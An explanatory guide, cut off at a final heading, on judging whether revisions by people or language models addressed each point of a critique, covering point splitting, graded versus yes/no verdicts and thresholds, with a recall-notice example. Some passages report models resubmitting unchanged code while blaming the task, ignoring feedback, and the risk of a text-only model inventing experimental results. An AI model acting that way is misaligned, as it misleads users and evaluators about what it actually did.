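# Judging Whether a Revision Addressed Each Point of a Critique

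## What it means for a revision to address a critique point

Judging a revision point by point means deciding, for each separate point the feedback raised, whether the new version dealt with it. The revision might be an essay rewritten after a teacher's comments, a program changed after a colleague's comments, or a language model's second answer after a user points out what was wrong with the first.

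A critique is written feedback on what is wrong with an output or what to change in it, and a critique point is one separately checkable problem or request within a critique. The revision is the new version of the output. A rater is a person who labels whether a revision addressed a point, for instance with yes, partly or no, and that label is the verdict. A model judge is a language model prompted to give verdicts in place of a person. A point counts as addressed when the revision fixes the problem or fulfills the request, whether or not the output as a whole improved. Much of the trouble in this field comes from forgetting that a point can be addressed without an overall improvement.

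### A recall notice with four points

In an invented example, a company recalls an electric kettle and drafts a notice to customers. A colleague critiques the draft in four points, and the writer sends back a revision 80 words longer.

| Point | What the revision does |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the recall date | Gives the date |
| 2. List the affected batch numbers and say where to find them on the product | Lists the batch numbers, with nothing on where to find them |
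| 3. Cut the apology to one sentence | Apologises in three sentences, beginning "in one sentence, we apologise" |
| 4. Make it clearer | Hard to tell, since the critique gives no test of clarity |

Raters would hardly disagree about the date. The batch-number point contains two requests in one sentence, and the revision meets one of them. The apology is hard to judge for a different reason. Its new opening suggests that the writer read the point, but the apology is still three sentences long. A verdict on "make it clearer" will mostly reflect the rater's taste.

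### Who needs such verdicts

Benchmark builders need correct verdicts on whether a revision addressed each point, because they compute a model's score from those verdicts. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains and let them revise for up to five turns. A model judge checked the answers against 9,898 yes/no checklist items. When the models receive feedback, it lists the items they have not yet met, so a wrong verdict distorts both the score and the instructions for the next revision.

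*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks from existing benchmarks, with feedback after each failure. For 842 of the revisions, a model labeled every change that the feedback requested. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a test suite called MR DRE to test research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Five agents revised reports on 266 questions in response to simulated user feedback, and a core set of 75 questions ran for up to four turns.

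People who train models on critiques worry instead that a judge will overlook genuine repairs, making good feedback look useless as training material. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a necessary detail. They added 1,000 samples from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. Two models of different sizes then revised the answers, once with the feedback and once without it.

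Teachers want to know whether a pupil can act on advice, and they cannot tell this from a mark for the finished essay. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Young Students' Writing Revisions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 600 pairs of first and second drafts by fifth and sixth graders. The pupils had argued for or against funding space exploration and then received automated feedback on their use of evidence. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each revision from 0 to 3.

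Editors and code reviewers want to know which of their comments people act on. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,652 review comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AI tools wrote 4,486 of them and people wrote 1,166. Human annotators labelled 150 comments, and language models labelled the full set.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in which the texts being revised were peer reviews of papers. An AI system sent reviewers 69,836 feedback items about 18,946 reviews, and each reviewer could edit the review or ignore the feedback. A model judge then checked the items for the 5,031 reviews that reviewers had updated.

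### Changed, addressed, better

People judging a revision tend to conflate whether the text changed, whether the change did what the critique point asked, and whether the text as a whole is better.

Change is the easiest to establish, since a program can quickly compare two versions. Thakkar and colleagues counted a review as updated when its edit distance from the original (the number of small edits needed to turn one text into the other) was more than five, which screens out typo fixes. Sun and colleagues classified the files under review as modified, renamed, deleted or unchanged.

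A revision can differ from the previous draft without addressing the feedback, as happened in one of the coding tasks that Yen and colleagues describe. The tests called a function whose name was missing from the task description, and the feedback after the first failure showed that name. Qwen3 Coder Flash, a coding model from Alibaba, returned its first program unchanged on the second and third attempts. Its fourth attempt came with a note attributing the mismatch to a copy-paste error in the task, but still used the old name. A file comparison would count that attempt as a change, even though the function had not been renamed. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, given the same feedback, renamed the function, kept its logic and passed.

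A text can also address a point without having changed. If the draft recall notice already gave the date in a footer that the critic overlooked, the writer could return it unchanged and it would still give the date. Yen and colleagues count a request as satisfied if the earlier attempt already met it and the next one still does. Sun and colleagues instead class every comment on an unchanged file as not addressed, which is defensible when the aim is to learn whether comments lead to code changes. But because their method looks only at later changes to the reviewed file, it would miss cases where a programmer resolved the comment by editing a different file.

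Even a thorough rewrite can fail to address a point. In another case from Yen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted as an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The first attempt answered the question, and the feedback objected that it should have declined. Each later attempt still defended painting. Only the recommended side job changed, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions, though no feedback had criticized it.

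A second example from the same study is harder to judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is acting as a strength coach for women when a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The model correctly refuses, but the grading criterion requires the refusal to be based explicitly on the user's gender. Every revision rewords the refusal but still cites the netball team. A lenient rater might accept this because playing on a men's team implies that the user is a man. The revisions still fail because of the word "explicitly", and a rater who skims the criterion will get the verdict wrong.

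A very small edit can be enough to address a critique point. In the study by Thakkar and colleagues, an ICLR reviewer had asked "How is the performance on Llama?", meaning Meta's family of open models. The reviewer then received AI feedback that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2-7B already, with a request to specify what else they wanted to know. In the revised review, the reviewer added only a few words to the question, but these supplied the requested detail by naming Llama3 and the alpaca dataset.

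How much a revision must do to address a point depends partly on the definition, and researchers use different ones. For conference reviews, Thakkar and colleagues count a feedback item as incorporated if the reviewer clearly integrated some part of it. For research reports, Chen and colleagues require a revision responding to feedback on content to cover the targeted criterion in full. A revision that lists the kettle's batch numbers without saying where to find them would pass the first test and fail the second.

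Calling a point "addressed" also doesn't establish what caused the fix. The writer of the recall notice may have added the date because a lawyer telephoned. To credit the critique, we need to know what happens without it, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had their models revise without feedback, and Thakkar and colleagues kept a control group of 22,364 reviews. Sun and colleagues define "addressed" as a comment leading to a code change, but they have no comparison of this kind. Their labels record only whether the later code does what the comment suggested.

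Whether a revision addressed a point is also separate from whether it improved the whole, and either can happen without the other. A research agent may add the material a user asked for but, in rewriting the report, lose passages the user was happy with. Chen and colleagues track such losses with the "break rate". They take the criteria that the earlier report covered at least in part and compute the share on which the new report scores lower. Without such a measure, an agent that added one requested paragraph but ruined half the report would look like a good reviser.

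In the study by Li and colleagues, some pupils were advised to elaborate on the evidence already in their essays. A pupil who adds new evidence instead may well end up with a stronger essay, but the revision still scores only 1 out of 3 under the scoring guide because it did not follow the feedback.

Researchers often measure overall quality by pairwise preference, asking a judge which of two versions is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompt the judge to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone, without mentioning the feedback. A judge who follows this prompt can reasonably prefer a version that skipped a minor point. But when only one version fixed a planted error, preferring the other is hard to defend, and the researchers count it as a mistake. In the kettle example, the revised notice serves customers better than the draft because it gives the date and the batch numbers, so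 a judge would be right to prefer it. But the critic couldn't learn from that preference whether the writer had cut the three-sentence apology.

Some measures deliberately combine the two questions. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues test whether a revision resolved the issue, they also ask the judge to check for new errors, and they reserve the top score for revisions that do not degrade the answer. On Li and colleagues' 0-to-3 scale, the score depends first on whether the pupil tried to follow the feedback, then on how much the use of evidence improved. Both are reasonable things to want from a revision, but combining them makes a low score harder to interpret, because the writer may have misread the point or may have followed it and revised badly.

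## Breaking a critique into checkable points

Critiques seldom arrive as tidy lists. A peer reviewer writes three paragraphs, or a user complains in one long message, and somebody has to turn the text into items that can each receive a verdict. There are four steps, in this order:

1. Split comments that ask for more than one thing.
2. Restate each piece as a question about the revision.
3. Merge duplicates.
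4. Decide which of the remaining questions anyone can answer.

Breaking a critique into checkable points determines which points are counted in the denominator of the addressed rate, the share of points that a revision addressed.

### Splitting and restating

A comment needs splitting if a revision could address one part of it and not another. For example, the revision addressed only half of the point about batch numbers in the recall notice. A rater who treats that point as a single item can only answer something like "partly", which doesn't tell the writer which half is missing. If the rater splits it in two, they can answer yes for one half and no for the other.

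Sun and colleagues had the same problem with code-review comments. Their annotators kept each comment whole and recorded whether programmers had acted on all of it or only some. In a sample of 50 comments from AI tools that review a whole file at a time, programmers acted on 13, but only partly on 11 of those. They fully addressed 39 of the 40 human comments they acted on. This is probably because people tend to make one request per comment, while these tools put all their suggestions for a file into one. The label "partly" doesn't show which suggestions programmers took up, which a developer of such a tool would want to know.

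Even crude splitting changes the count a lot. One tool in the study posted single comments that covered several files, so the researchers split its comments by file, which raised the count from 399 to 773.

A critique can also be split too finely. "Cite a source or cut the claim" is one point, because a writer who does either has done what the critic asked. Similarly, checking whether the notice lists every batch number needs only one question, not one for each number.

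The restated question should be about the text, not the writer's effort. A revision that cuts the apology from five sentences to three would pass "Did the writer shorten the apology?" even though the critic asked for one sentence. The question should also keep the critique's qualifiers. The strength coach's refusal failed because the criterion included the word "explicitly", and it would have passed a question that omitted the word.

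It is safer to word every question so that "yes" means the writer did what the critic asked, especially when the critic asked the writer to remove or avoid something. Some of Chen and colleagues' criteria describe content that a report should not contain, and the judge is supposed to give a score of 1 when that content is present. The model judge sometimes gave a 1 because the report had avoided the content, so Chen and colleagues had to add a reminder to the prompt.

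Applied to the recall notice, these rules give four questions and one leftover:

| Point as written | Question about the revision | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the recall date | Does the notice give the recall date? | Yes |
| 2. List the affected batch numbers and say where to find them on the product | Does the notice list all the affected batch numbers? | Yes |
| | Does the notice say where on the kettle to find the batch number? | No |
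| 3. Cut the apology to one sentence | Is the apology one sentence long? | No |
| 4. Make it clearer | None, unless the critic explains what was unclear | |

Recent studies test only indirectly whether two people, or two models, would split the same critique in the same way. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to split the peer reviews of about 19,000 ICLR submissions into self-contained units and pair each unit with the authors' reply. They instructed the model to stay close to the reviewer's wording and skip pure praise. Human checkers found the model's labels about 94% accurate, both on whether the authors had agreed with a unit and on what they had promised to do about it, but the check did not cover where the model had split the reviews.

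Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 list the separate suggestions in each comment. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotators 94.5% of the time on whether a comment contained any usable suggestion, which is easier to judge than whether the list was right.

Yen and colleagues had two Claude models independently list what the feedback had requested for each of 165 revisions, then judge whether the revising model had met all, some or none of the requests. Their verdicts agreed on 80% of the revisions. The disagreements could come from different lists or from different verdicts on the same list, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them. Agreement was lowest on a benchmark where the critic asked probing questions instead of giving instructions. Differences between the lists might explain this, because an annotator has to infer a request from a question before judging whether the revision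 met it.

Before collecting verdicts, it helps to have two people separately split a small sample of critiques into points and compare their lists. This takes an afternoon. Otherwise, disagreements about how to split the critiques will later look like disagreements about the verdicts.

### Removing duplicates

Critics repeat themselves, sometimes within a single review. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which one AI agent wrote and revised papers and another reviewed them. In a sample review, the AI reviewer objects that a paper does not explain how it chose the worked examples in its prompts, or how it flipped the labels on those examples. Under suggestions for improvement, the same reviewer asks for a clearer explanation of both, so the four comments contain only two separate points.

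Another reviewer of the same paper wanted a proper analysis of why flipping the labels had the effects it did. This is a separate point about the same experiment, because the authors could describe the procedure fully without explaining the result. Two requests are duplicates when any edit that satisfies one would also satisfy the other.

If duplicate points stay in the list, a single repair or omission counts twice. It is better to merge them and record how many critics raised each point. Some people may want to give repeated points more weight, on the theory that reviewers repeat what matters, and the record lets them do so openly. Mun and colleagues, for example, treat a problem that several reviewers raised as a sign of importance.

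Models can do much of the matching. Mun and colleagues first discarded pairs of comments with low text similarity, then asked GPT-5.2 whether each remaining pair made the same point. On pairs written by human reviewers, its answers had an F1 score of 0.867 against human labels. F1 penalizes both missed and false matches, and a score of 1 means there were none. GPT-5.2's score is good enough for a first pass, as long as somebody reads the proposed merges.

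### Deciding which points can be judged

Some comments contain nothing a rater can check. Sun and colleagues therefore sort comments into three classes before checking whether anyone acted on them. "None" means the comment contains no issue or suggestion, as with "Amazing!" or a bare summary of the code. "General" means it gives only advice too broad to check, such as "Suggest to test thoroughly". "Valid" means it contains at least one specific suggestion that a programmer could act on. GPT-4.1 classified 70% of all the comments as valid, and the study did not check whether programmers had addressed the other 30%.

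Yen and colleagues label each request as valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid, and drop only the invalid ones. Their example of an invalid request is a test that contradicts the task description. They excluded 131 of 1,035 labeled revisions from their results because the feedback contained no valid request.

Both filters use the word "valid", but they remove different things. Sun and colleagues call a comment valid if it is specific enough to act on, even if it is bad advice. Yen and colleagues call a request invalid if the reviser would be wrong to follow it, however specific it is. The code-review filter of Sun and colleagues would remove "Make it clearer" as general advice, while the scheme of Yen and colleagues would presumably class it as unclear or interpretive and keep it. A precise instruction to put the wrong date in the recall notice would pass the code-review filter, but Yen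 and colleagues would remove it. Mun and colleagues use "valid" in a third sense, to record whether the criticized paper's authors accepted the criticism.

An evaluator should record separately whether a rater can check each point and whether a good reviser should follow it. Vague points are evidence about the critic. Wrong points matter more for judging the reviser, because a model that correctly declines a mistaken request would lose credit under a simple count of addressed points.

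The timing of the filter also matters. The human annotators in the code-review study used only the comment and the code under review to decide whether a comment was valid, before looking at what programmers changed. The model annotator in the study by Yen and colleagues was given the next attempt when it listed the requests. Having the revision available makes it easier for an annotator to call a request unclear because the revision missed it, or to list one because the revision happens to meet it.

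### What the filter does to the numbers

The code-review sample shows how far a filter can move a result. Of the 50 file-level AI comments, one contained no suggestion, 15 were general and 34 were valid. Programmers addressed 13 of the 34 at least partly. Over all 50 comments that is 26%, and over the valid ones it is 38%. The same calculation for the other two sources, AI tools that comment on a specific block of changed lines and human reviewers, gives:

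| Source of 50 comments | Valid | Addressed at least partly | Share of all 50 | Share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, whole file | 34 | 13 | 26% | 38% |
| AI, specific block | 42 | 18 | 36% | 43% |
| Human | 44 | 40 | 80% | 91% |

Each row covers 50 comments, so labeling a few of them differently would shift any of these figures by several points. The figures are also higher than the rates for all the comments the reviewers posted, because Sun and colleagues sampled only comments on files that later changed.

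The 26% and 38% figures suit different purposes. A team deciding whether to install the tool should look at the 26%, because its programmers will have to read the vague comments along with the useful ones. Someone studying whether programmers take up concrete advice from an AI should use the 38%. The filtered figure is easy to abuse, though, because doubling a tool's output with empty remarks would leave it unchanged, even though the share of all comments taken up would fall by half.

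The filter also removes different things from different sources. Almost everything it removed from the file-level AI comments was advice too general to check, while all six human comments it removed contained no suggestion, a class that includes simple praise. Leaving out praise seems uncontroversial because nobody meant it as a request, but excluding vague advice is harder to defend when the study is about the critic's quality.

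### Points that rewording cannot meet, and points already met

A reviser may be unable to meet a request even when it is specific and correct. Li, Gu and colleagues compared 22 AI-written papers with their revisions. Of the reviewers' 250 complaints, GPT-5 judged that 133 recurred when the revised papers were reviewed. Rewording could not resolve 56 of these, which required additions such as new figures, tests on more models or comparisons with other methods. The revising agent could only edit text. It had even predicted the results in the original papers, because running experiments would have taken too long.

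Whether a point is unmeetable therefore depends on who is revising. A human author with a month to spare could run many of those comparisons. It makes sense to leave such points out when measuring how well a text-only reviser follows advice, and to keep them when judging whether the revised paper addresses the reviewers' points. They also need to be marked before anyone collects verdicts, because a language model that cannot run an experiment can still make up a table of results. The answer to "Does the paper compare the method with a baseline?" would then be yes, even though no one ran the comparison.

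*LLM-REVal* also shows how excluding unmeetable requests can inflate a result. Of its 250 complaints, 133 came back in the second review. Two co-authors checked the other 117 and agreed that the revision had made improvements on 81 of them, which is 32% of all 250. Excluding the 56 unmeetable complaints leaves 194 and raises the rate to 42%. (The paper reports 47% because it puts the remainder at 174, which does not match its own counts.) The rate could only rise, because the researchers removed unmeetable requests only from the recurring complaints, which they had already treated as insufficiently addressed. An impossible request that the second review happened not to repeat would have stayed in.

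A critique can also ask for something the original already had, like the recall date that a critic overlooked in the footer. Checking the original draft against each question before reading the revision will catch these points. They are rare when people write the critique and more common when models do. In the ICLR data, Mun and colleagues found that authors answered human reviewers by pointing to something already in the paper for 2.1% of the comments they accepted as valid and 1.3% of those they did not. When 13 researchers assessed AI feedback on their own papers, the figures were 3.1% to 8.1% for comments they accepted and 4.6% to 24.2% for those they did not, depending on the model.

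Yen and colleagues count points that the original answer already met as satisfied, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the final text. It is too generous as a measure of how a reviser responds to feedback, since a model that returns its answer unchanged gets credit for these points. A separate label, "already met", takes little extra work and lets evaluators include or exclude these points depending on their aim.

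### Starting from the checklist

Benchmark builders can avoid most of this work by writing the checklist first, testing an answer against it, and building the critique from the items the answer failed. Each point is then already a question, and the critique leaves out points the answer has met, to the extent that the judge marks them correctly.

Lee and colleagues built RefineBench this way. Some of their source problems came with grading criteria from the universities that set them. For most of the others, they gave several language models the problem and a reference answer, asked for a checklist, then reviewed and edited the result by hand. Problems have 9.9 checklist items on average.

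GPT-4.1 first applied each checklist to the reference answer, and the 1.1% of items that the answer failed were discarded. Six experts with doctorates then reviewed the 854 items for 100 of the problems and judged 821 (96.1%) appropriate for evaluating an answer.

The expert result is more reassuring than the automatic one. The automatic check catches items that contradict the reference answer, but it passes items so trivial that any answer would satisfy them, as well as items that require the reference answer's approach when another would be just as good. GPT-4.1 also helped draft the checklists and later served as the benchmark's judge, so it was partly checking its own work. The experts could say whether each item was appropriate, but their yes-or-no answers don't show whether the list left something out or asked for the same thing twice.

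A ready-made checklist also lets researchers control how much the critique reveals. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist to the models, which handled the revealed items well but struggled with the rest. This comparison is hard to make with an ordinary critique because nobody has listed the problems the critic didn't mention.

A list of failed checklist items does not read much like something a user would write. To make the feedback more realistic, Chen and colleagues pick criteria that a report failed and give a model the judge's explanation of each low score. The model then writes the kind of message a dissatisfied user might send. The researchers already know which criterion each message is based on, so nobody has to split the message into separate points afterwards. Two of the researchers rated 50 messages about content and 50 about formatting on whether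 they sounded natural, fitted the draft and gave the agent something concrete to do. The scores were close to the maximum.

Those high scores also show that the simulated feedback is clearer than real feedback. An agent can act on nearly every simulated message, whereas almost a third of the file-level comments in the code-review sample were not actionable. Real users are vague and sometimes contradict themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves this out, and they expect agents to do worse with such feedback.

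A critic who works from the checklist also knows the grading criteria, which most real critics don't. Yen and colleagues measured the effect of this knowledge on a benchmark of specialist reasoning tasks. They counted how many of the requirements a model failed in its first attempt were met in its best later attempt. Models met 73.8% of these requirements when the critiques came from a model that could see the grading criteria, but only 36.8% when the critic could not see them. That is almost the same as the 36.5% they met by trying again from scratch without feedback.

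A score against a hidden checklist can't show whether the models ignored the second kind of critique or followed it fully and were graded on something else. To find out whether a revision addressed the critique its writer received, somebody still has to split that critique into points.

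## Choosing between yes/no and graded verdicts

Once the critique is a list of questions, the evaluator has to decide which answers a rater may give. Yes and no are enough for the date in the recall notice, but the apology is harder to judge. If the draft apologized in five sentences and the revision does so in three, the writer has made half the cut the critic asked for, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that a no, a "partly" or a 2 out of 3.

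### The scales in use

The revision studies introduced above use five different scales:

| Text being revised | Possible verdicts | What the top verdict requires |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | True, false | The reviewer clearly integrated some part of the feedback |
| Model answers | Yes, partly, no (for each request) | The new attempt satisfies the request |
| Code | Uncertain, unaddressed, partly, fully | The programmer addressed every suggestion in the comment |
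| Pupils' essays | 0, 1, 2, 3 | The pupil's use of evidence improved substantively |
| Research reports | 0, 0.5, 1 | The report satisfies the criterion |

The peer-review scale can be hard to apply even though it has only two labels. In the prompt from Thakkar and colleagues, the definition sounds lenient, but the model judge must also answer "false" if the reviewer's original comment survives word for word. One of their own examples of incorporated feedback breaks that rule. A reviewer had complained that a paper barely covered visual tasks other than classification, and the AI feedback suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection or segmentation. The reviewer left the complaint unchanged and pasted the suggested questions after it. Most people would say the reviewer took the advice, but under the rule the judge must answer "false".

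For code, Sun and colleagues allow "partly" only if the programmer completely addressed at least one of the suggestions in a comment. If a comment makes a single suggestion and the programmer follows half of it, "unaddressed" is the only label that fits their definitions.

On the essay scale, a 0 means the pupil did not try to follow the feedback, a 1 means an attempt that did not improve the use of evidence, a 2 means slight improvement, and a 3 means substantive improvement. Li and colleagues also define each score for each kind of feedback. A pupil told to add evidence gets a 3 for adding more than one new piece, a 2 for repeating evidence already in the essay, and a 1 for only explaining the old evidence. Calling repetition a slight improvement seems generous. But the researchers based the guide on what fifth and sixth graders did with their feedback, and the scores would mean something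 else for adult writers.

Chen and colleagues give their judge almost no guidance on the middle level. Their prompt for research reports says only to score 0.5 if the report "partially satisfies the criterion." This matters less for their headline result, because they count feedback on content as incorporated only at the full score (or at 0, for criteria that describe unwanted content). The middle level does affect the break rate, where a fall from 1 to 0.5 counts as a loss. An agent therefore gets no credit for partly fixing a problem but is fully penalized for partly spoiling something that was fine. Each choice is defensible, but subtracting one rate from the other does not measure net progress. For feedback on formatting, they drop the middle level and ask for a yes or a no.

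### Two meanings of "partly"

"Partly" can mean that a revision met some of several requests, or that it half met a single request. Sun and colleagues define it the first way. Yen and colleagues label each request separately, so their "partly" has the second sense. They then sort whole revisions into three groups, one of which combines both senses. A revision "addresses some" of the feedback if it fully or partly satisfies at least one request without fully satisfying them all. That group could include a revision that meets four requests out of five and another that only half meets one.

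Splitting the critique removes the first meaning, as it did for the batch numbers in the recall notice. It doesn't help with the apology, where the critic made one request with a clear target and the writer missed it by two sentences. An evaluator could add an easier question, such as whether the apology is shorter than four sentences, but the critic never asked for that. Splitting would not have helped with the strength coach either, whose refusal implied the required reason without stating it. A middle label is for cases like these, and the evaluator has to decide how much of a request a revision must meet to earn it.

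### When "uncertain" needs its own label

Unsure raters may also choose "partly" because it feels like a safe compromise. This gives "partly" a third meaning, which is unhelpful because it describes the rater's uncertainty instead of the revision.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by using the label "uncertain" when the available information isn't enough to decide, mainly because somebody deleted the file or restructured much of the code. If a reviewer asks for a fix to a function and the file is later deleted, the problem is gone, but nobody can tell whether the programmer acted on the comment.

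Uncertain cases are rare but unevenly spread. In the full set, 76 of the 3,955 comments with a usable suggestion were labeled uncertain, and human reviewers had written roughly 49 of those 76. Sun and colleagues count uncertain cases as not addressed when they report rates, so 60% of human comments count as addressed. Excluding the uncertain cases would raise that rate to about 63%, while the rate for the most widely used AI tool would stay at 4.2%. They do exclude these cases when they study which features of a comment make programmers act on it.

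A separate "uncertain" label is useful when the evidence is missing and more careful reading would not supply it, but it is a poor substitute for defining the verdicts. If raters keep choosing "uncertain" with the full text in front of them, the question probably needs rewriting, or the point was too vague to keep in the list.

"Not applicable" is a separate kind of verdict. Chen and colleagues' checklist for presentation includes an item on whether a report's tables are complete and readable. If a report has no tables, the judge gives a score of −1, which excludes the item, so that a report cannot pass simply by having nothing to check. With revisions, somebody has to decide in advance how to judge a point when the writer deletes what the critic complained about. Deleting a badly labeled table may be a good response to "fix the labels", or it may be a way of avoiding the work.

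### The recall notice on three scales

This table scores the recall notice with strict yes/no verdicts, with an added middle level, and with the essay study's four levels adapted to a notice. It leaves out the critique point "make it clearer" because nobody can check it.

| Question | Yes/no | Yes/partly/no | 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the notice give the recall date? | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Does it list all the affected batch numbers? | Yes | Yes | 3 |
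| Does it say where on the kettle to find the batch number? | No | No | 0 |
| Is the apology one sentence long? | No | Partly | 2 |

The yes/no column gives an addressed rate of 50%. In the second column, the rate is 50% if only "yes" counts and 75% if "partly" also counts. The last column totals 8 points out of 12, or 67%, although adding the scores treats the step from no attempt to a failed attempt as equal to the step from slight to substantive improvement.

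Without the split, the critique has three checkable points, and two of them, the batch numbers and the apology, get a "partly". The rate is then 33% if "partly" counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success. Splitting the point about batch numbers shrinks that gap from 67 percentage points to 25, and the remaining 25 come from the apology.

The verdicts in the graded columns also depend on the draft. If the original apology had also been three sentences long, the new opening, "in one sentence, we apologise", would be an attempt without improvement, which is a 1 on the essay scale and presumably a "no" in the middle column. The yes/no verdict would be the same either way, so a rater can give it without seeing the draft, which saves time and removes one source of disagreement.

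### How much the threshold changes the result

Calculating an addressed rate from a graded scale requires a threshold. Of the 842 revisions in the study by Yen and colleagues, 367 addressed all of the feedback, 289 addressed some of it and 186 addressed none. The rate is 44% if success means addressing all of the feedback, and 78% if addressing some of it is enough. Both figures are correct, so the same data could be reported as models addressing feedback 78% of the time or as models failing to address it more often than not.

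Giving half credit to the middle group yields 61%, but there is no particular reason to give every case in it half credit, since the cases range from a nearly complete repair to one half-met request among many.

The range is wider still for the essays. Across all 600 pupils, the human scores were 118 zeros, 215 ones, 200 twos and 67 threes. About 80% of the pupils at least tried to follow the feedback, 44.5% improved their use of evidence at least slightly, and only 11% improved it substantively. A school could report any of these three percentages as the share of pupils who "responded to feedback".

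Changing the threshold for counting a comment as addressed can also change how sources of comments compare, because some sources produce more partial fixes than others. Sun and colleagues used a model judge, which classified 56% of human comments as fully addressed and another 4% as partly addressed. For the most widely used AI tool, which reviews a whole file at a time, the figures were 0.5% and 3.7%. Programmers acted on human comments about 14 times as often as on this tool's comments if partial fixes count, and more than 100 times as often if they don't. The tool puts many suggestions into each comment, so a strict threshold lowers its score because of its format as well as the quality of its advice.

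### The case for each kind of scale

Yes/no verdicts require the evaluator to set only one threshold for each question, and they allow only two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the judge calls a point addressed but the human reference does not, and a false negative is the reverse. Three labels allow six kinds of error, and four allow twelve. Some of these errors are much worse than others, so agreement is usually weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones.

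The argument for graded verdicts is that they show partial fixes. Someone editing the recall notice would want to know that the apology is shorter but still too long, since a plain "no" could also mean that the writer ignored the request. In the study by Yen and colleagues, revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never passed the task's own tests, while those that addressed some of it passed more often. Counting both groups as "no" would have hidden this difference.

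The extra detail in graded verdicts can also help in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares models trained on people's toxicity ratings with five, three or two levels. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Toxicity ratings are quite different from verdicts on a critique point, so this result supports only the general idea that merging levels discards information a model could have learned from.

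### What the experiments show

The evidence most often used to support binary verdicts comes from grading research reports against checklists. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine experts and three model judges labeled checklist criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured agreement between the models and the experts with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The researchers conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

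That conclusion is too strong, because nobody in the experiment answered a yes/no question. The binary figures come from relabeling "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" in the three-level verdicts, which removes any disagreement between those two labels. A judge that guessed at random among three equally common labels would have a macro-F1 of 0.33. Merging two of the labels afterwards would raise it to 0.50 without improving the judge's accuracy on the original task. That 17-point rise is nearly as large as the one Sharma and colleagues observed.

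*DRBench Pro* (2026) repeats the comparison with other judges and has the same limitation. It uses 3,695 verdicts on 12 research reports, checked against labels that people had reviewed:

| Judge | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, two labels | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.087 |

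DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Qwen 3.8 Max with two labels but clearly loses to it with three. DeepSeek seems to be good at recognizing a fully satisfied criterion but poor at telling a partial answer from a failed one. An evaluator who chooses a judge by its two-label score may therefore choose the wrong one for three-label verdicts.

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found only one such comparison that concerns revisions, and it also merges labels afterwards. Sun and colleagues' model judge matched the human label for 86.1% of code-review comments when it chose among six labels, and for 91.5% once the labels were merged into "addressed" and everything else. "Partly" counts as addressed here, unlike in *ResearchRubrics*. Two of the six labels describe whether the comment contained a usable suggestion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scale used to judge the revision.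 The search found no experiment in which people judged the same revisions once with yes/no questions and once with graded ones.

A yes/no scale does not guarantee that raters will agree. The studies here report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes/no criteria and reached a kappa of 0.82. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts marked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion and reached only 0.59. Sun and colleagues' annotators used six labels and still agreed more than the *PRBench* experts, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.76. Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the two yes/no studies suggests that the number of labels matters less than how clearly the criteria distinguish them.

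A binary scale can also hide a disagreement about partial fixes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that human experts found, but were stricter than the experts about when a criterion was satisfied. The paper suggests that people and models interpret partial fulfillment differently. If so, the experts were passing half-met criteria that the models failed, and a middle label would have made this easy to see.

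*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested finer numerical scales more directly. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and unlike in the checklist studies, every rater used every scale. Average human and model ratings agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, and the 0-to-100 scale did better than the 0-to-10 one, so the result is not evidence that fewer levels are better. The study included no yes/no scale, and the best range varied from one benchmark to another. It does establish that converting scores from one scale to another by simple arithmetic is unsafe, because on open-ended tasks such as judging summaries, the same model gave noticeably different ratings when only the range changed.

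### A rule for choosing

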